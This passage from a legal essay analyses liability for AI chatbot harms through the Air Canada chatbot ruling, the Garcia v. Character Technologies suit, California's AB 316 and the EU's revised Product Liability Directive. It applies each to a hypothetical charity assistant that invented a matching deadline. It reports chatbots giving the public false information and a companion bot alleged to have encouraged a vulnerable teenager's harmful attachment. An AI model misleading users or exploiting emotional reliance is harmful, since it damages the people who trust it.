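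Air Canada had denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it seemed to make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. It also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, since customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another.

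The pledge email resembles the chatbot's answer because in both cases an organisation let software give the public false information in its name. But the decision came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not discuss whoever had built the chatbot. Moffatt was also a paying customer, and it is less clear that a charity owes donors the same duty.

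The donor may also be able to have her gift cancelled. English courts can do this if the giver made a serious enough mistake, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Pitt v Holt* (2013). She would not have to prove that the charity was at fault, but a mistake about when matching ends might not be serious enough.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character Technologies' platform, Character.AI. She claimed that the companies had designed and released, without adequate safeguards, a system that posed foreseeable risks to vulnerable users. According to Gervais and Nay, her case did not depend on the chatbot having meant him harm.

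The defendants asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, the court allowed most of the claims to continue but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. It said it was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. It also treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. US courts had often treated software instead as information or a service, to which strict liability for defective products did not apply.

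At this stage, a US court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The court later refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early. In January 2026, the parties reported that they had agreed to settle, without publishing the terms. No jury considered the evidence, and no higher court decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech.

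The case shows that a claimant can base an argument on a chatbot's apparent feelings without proving that it has any. If a company designs a system to seem caring, it can expect some users to rely on it as they would on a caring person. Gervais and Nay describe such design choices as a substitute for proof of intent. The word "intent" may claim more than the case supports, since a company can intend to keep users talking without intending to harm them. The claims that continued did not require proof that the company intended harm.

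### California's rule on autonomy

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits against people or companies that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

In the pledge case, neither the charity nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the assistant invented the deadline without human involvement. The same would apply to the volunteer if she counts as having used the AI. Defendants therefore cannot use the system's autonomy as Oliver feared, at least not as a defence on its own.

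The donor still has to establish a claim, such as negligence, because the statute does not itself make anybody liable. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The charity could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a false deadline, or that a suspicious volunteer should have spoken up. The statute forbids the argument that the system acted autonomously, but defendants can still argue that nobody could foresee what it would do. These two arguments may be hard to separate, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

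### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has instead extended its rules on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

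A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias's point that nobody could predict what a learning machine would do therefore does not give its manufacturer a general excuse for damage that the directive covers.

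The directive also makes some facts easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut that presumption.

If a defect and another person's act both cause the damage, that act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though national law may let the manufacturer recover money from that person. Compensation can fall if the victim was also at fault. The directive usually does not cover the deployer unless the deployer also counts as a manufacturer, for example because it substantially modified the product.

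It is uncertain how the directive will apply to harmful text. Its introductory text says that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A chatbot's advice is information produced by software, so courts will have to decide when a dangerous answer is a defect in the software and when it is only bad information.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes. A family in Garcia's position might be able to claim under it, but the donor could not, because she has lost only money. She would need a claim under national law, such as misrepresentation or mistake. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but abandoned it in 2025.
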